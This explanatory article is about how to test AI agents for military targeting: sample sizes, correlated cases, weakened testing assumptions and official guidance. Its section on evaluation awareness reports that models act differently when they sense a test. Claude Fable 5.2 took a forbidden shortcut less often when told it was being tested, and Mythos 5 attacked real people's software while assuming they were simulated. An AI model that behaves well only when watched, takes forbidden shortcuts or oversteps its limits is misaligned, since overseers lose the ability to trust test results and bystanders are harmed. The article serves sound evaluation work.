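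Testing people's vigilance also takes a large sample. If a staff catches 8 of 10 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. Narrowing that range to about ten points either way takes about 60 planted errors. The errors must also be rare, because frequent ones would put the staff on guard. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, the staff must work through 3,000 to encounter 60 errors. At the 72 seconds per decision that the Army hopes for, 20 people would finish in three hours. At an hour per case, they would need almost four 40-hour weeks.

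### What this means for a 30-day schedule

A model can probably work through 3,000 test cases in a day or so, but people have to establish the right answers first. If each case takes an analyst one hour, preparing all 3,000 would occupy about 19 people full-time for a month. A human baseline of 1,440 cases at the same pace would occupy nine more people for a month. A test office that has lost at least half its staff could hardly do this from scratch for every new model.

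Two analysts could prepare 300 test cases in 30 days. If the system made no errors on them, that would be evidence that its error rate is below 1% for one task in one setting. If the Pentagon wanted the same assurance for five different regions, it would need 300 cases from each.

### Why 300 cases may count as 100

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. Real target files rarely meet this condition. Files on buildings in the same town may rely on the same satellite image and the same analyst's entries, so one bad source can cause errors in many cases.

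Suppose testers take 10 buildings from each of 30 towns, and errors within a town have a correlation of 0.2. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. The 300 cases provide about as much information as 107 independent ones, so if the system makes no errors, the test supports an error rate below roughly 2.8% instead of 1%. Testers can reduce the problem by choosing fewer buildings per town from more towns.

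Asking a model about the same building 300 times does not solve it either, because the model can be consistently wrong.

An agent's steps within a case also depend on one another, because mistakes compound. If an agent takes 20 steps, gets each right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it completes the whole task correctly only about 82% of the time. If it also remembers earlier cases, the order of the cases can affect the results. Clearing its memory between cases avoids this, but the test then doesn't show how the agent would perform after a staff had used it for a month.

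### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mainly from American, British and NATO organizations, and found 240 distinct testing practices. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices depend on, and argue that agents weaken all eight. The examples in the table come from headquarters scenarios they invented.

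| What established tests assume | How an agent can weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behavior into types and try an example of each | Two transfers of units look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected an hour before it starts |
| Testers know what information the system will receive | The agent decides for itself which ships and sensors to query |
| The connected tools and databases stay the same | An ally's system joins the network after approval, with its own rules of engagement |
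| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Small early differences grow, so two staffs with the same problem get different plans |
| Results remain valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory alters its behavior while the software version stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and nobody can tell whether it reacted to new intelligence or misread the commander |
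| Parts that work separately will work together | Supply, strike and reconnaissance agents each produce a sound plan, but assume different positions for the same forces |
| A person can notice a problem and intervene in time | The agent sets the pace of work, so officers have the least time when fighting is heaviest |

A program can pass every required test without giving anyone a good reason to expect the same behavior in the field. Even if the test results are accurate and the claims are the right ones to make, the results support those claims only if the system behaves in the headquarters as it did in the test.

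This is a serious problem for Agent Network, but a smaller one for a chatbot that summarizes a file and then forgets it. The study leaves out chatbots that keep no context between requests, so it is a poor guide to some of the ways Maven's users have used language models. Richard and colleagues inferred the eight weaknesses from how agents and test methods work, and did not test any agents. They relied on public documents and about a dozen interviews with people they knew, so classified programs may already have solved some of the problems.

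Human staffs break most of these assumptions too. Officers remember past cases, choose their own sources, reinterpret orders and move to other jobs. Armed forces put a staff through exercises, supervise it and later recertify it, rather than demanding proof that it will always behave the same way. An agent may need similar treatment, but copies of the same model can all make the same mistake at once, whereas an officer's colleagues may not share a misunderstanding.

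### Narrowing one claim until it can be tested

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence can't support broad claims about what an agent will do, but that narrower claims are possible if test methods mature. Suppose a headquarters wants a tool that warns when a proposed target is a school or clinic. Its staff might narrow their claim about the tool in four stages.

| Claim | What is wrong with it |
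|---|---|
| The system makes targeting safer | No result could clearly prove it false |
| The system recognizes civilian buildings | It names no region, data, error rate or type of building |
| The system flags at least 99% of schools and clinics among fixed targets in one named province | The model, its memory or the images may change after the test |
| Until April 15, 2027, version A flags at least 99% of schools and clinics among fixed targets in that province, if its memory starts empty and it has an image less than 30 days old | Testers can support this with 95% confidence if it flags all of 300 independently chosen schools and clinics |

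The final claim does not cover mosques, homes, moving targets or buildings that an enemy has disguised. It also does not cover false alarms, so a tool that flagged every building would pass the test in the table. Testers therefore need a second claim about how often the tool wrongly flags military buildings.

The headquarters can build some of these limits into the software. For example, a rule could stop the agent from clearing a target if the newest image is more than 30 days old. This rule checks a date, so it is much easier to test than the agent's judgment.

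The expiry date in this example is three months after a test that ends on January 15. That period is a judgment about how quickly buildings, data and enemy behavior change, not a statistical result, and in a fast-moving war it might be two weeks. The claim should expire immediately if the model, its tools or its data sources change. One named officer should be responsible for the claim and must either renew it with new evidence or withdraw the tool.

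Between tests, the staff can keep a frozen copy of the approved system and run it on a sample of the live cases that the working version handles. Richard and colleagues list this as one way to detect drift in an agent. If the two versions begin to disagree, something in the working version's memory has probably changed its behavior. That change may be an improvement, so an analyst has to examine the disagreements to judge which version is right. The staff should also record how often officers reject recommendations and why. A rejection rate that falls to almost zero could mean that the tool has become very good or that officers have stopped reading its recommendations.

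### When the model notices the test

Test results may also fail to carry over to the field because models can often tell when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

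A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 tried to count the cases in which awareness of a test affected a real choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

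A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it tentative. If the result holds for other tasks, testers who announce a test could make a system look far more disciplined than it is in use.

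Test scores can also be too low. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results a great deal if the description was right and hurt them if it was wrong. So a model may fail because it has guessed the wrong purpose, and test designers can't correct for models' awareness of being tested by subtracting a few points from every score.

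Armed forces design exercises to look like war, so a model that has learned to recognize exercises could mistake a real operation for one. Something similar happened at AISI in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with its test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later simulations the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. Other companies' models behaved similarly. In a headquarters, an agent that believed a target list was fictional might not check it for schools.

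Running the system beside the old method best addresses this problem, because the model receives the same requests and data as it will in use. Testers can also replay old cases without labels such as "exercise", and compare test results with those from real work, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Developers are moving toward combining several methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. A military customer still has to repeat the work with its own data, because OpenAI cannot simulate classified target files it has not seen.

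### What official guidance says

Official advice dates from a period when models changed only when they were updated. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) advised the US Air Force and Space Force on testing AI. It noted that the Pentagon's 2020 general instruction on testing did not discuss AI, and that nobody below the Air Force secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to change how the whole department tested AI. The committee wanted a general or senior civilian with expertise in both AI and testing to take charge, with money and staff.

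The committee also wanted developers, testers and users to work together from the start, and to keep testing after a system is in use. Users who retrain a model in the field should run the old tests again, because new data can make a model worse, especially if an enemy has tampered with the data.

Newer guidance covers more of the problem. Citing a 2024 guide to testing integrated systems from the Pentagon's AI office, Richard and colleagues point out that an assembled system can behave in ways that no single component explains. They also cite a 2026 definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, under which testing should help people understand and improve a system as well as show that it is safe and fit for purpose. A test that serves all those aims has to report how a system fails as well as whether it passes.

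The advice agrees on continuous testing but does not fully settle what should trigger it. The National Academies tied repeat tests to retraining. However, an agent can change through its memory or a new tool without being retrained, and Richard and colleagues found that, in existing practice, testing still waits for a declared software release. Monitoring methods are also better at detecting changes in the incoming data than changes in what an agent does with it. Setting a fixed expiry date for approval would cover some of this gap, because it does not depend on anyone noticing a change.

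Another gap is in testing human supervision. Richard and colleagues identify it as one of the eight weakened assumptions but do not assess how to test it, because that requires experiments with operators. They call this the largest gap. Without such experiments, a promise of human oversight is evidence only that an operator will be present.

### Is all this too slow?

Supporters of rapid fielding can cite the National Academies, which warned that treating AI like traditional hardware would probably cause unnecessary delays. Fixed requirements could even lead the military to discard a system that did better than expected, just because it missed a narrow specification. Project Maven avoided some of this delay by looking for needs the Pentagon had already approved and matching commercial software to them.

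Systems good enough to pass also take the longest to test, because bad ones usually fail early. A model that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 60 cases, so testers who allow no mistakes can often reject it on the first day.

Automation can save a lot of testing time, because software can run thousands of stored cases overnight, cut off data feeds, insert false reports and log every step. It is less reliable at judging the results. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no AI judge performed well on every kind of task, and another study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They recommend using AI judges to explore results and decide what people should look at first, but not to give final approval.

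Reusing tests saves even more, because the 19 people who prepared the 3,000 cases do not have to repeat that work for the next model. The cases must stay secret, or vendors may train on them, and testers have to replace some regularly as buildings and tactics change. Frequent reuse also gives weak models more chances to pass by luck. If 32 models are tested in a year, all slightly too inaccurate and each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 81%. A second set of cases, used only for models that pass the first, would catch most of the models that passed by luck.

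Kane and Chaudhry would also speed up security authorization by letting a model run provisionally on a military network while security staff monitor it. They would not relax accuracy tests, and they would keep a model out of targeting cells until its accuracy had been proven against an analyst baseline. This division is sensible because monitoring can reveal a network intruder within hours, but a mislabeled building may go unnoticed until after the strike.

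With these savings, 30 days could be enough to retest a new version for a job that its predecessor already does. A headquarters that had stored cases, a human baseline and trained testers could run the automated and deception tests in the first week and a staff exercise in the second. It could then run the new model beside the old one for two weeks. At the rate of strikes in Iran, it would have almost 4,800 targets to compare in that time. In peacetime it might have only a few dozen and would have to rely mainly on stored cases.

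Introducing AI to a new job takes longer because the test cases and the baseline do not exist yet. The Pentagon could start preparing both before choosing a model, and Kane and Chaudhry suggest that Congress fund independent centers to do such work, perhaps at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Until both are ready, a commander who urgently needs a tool could still approve it for a narrow task after a shorter test. The approval should list the steps the testers skipped and expire within days unless they complete them.
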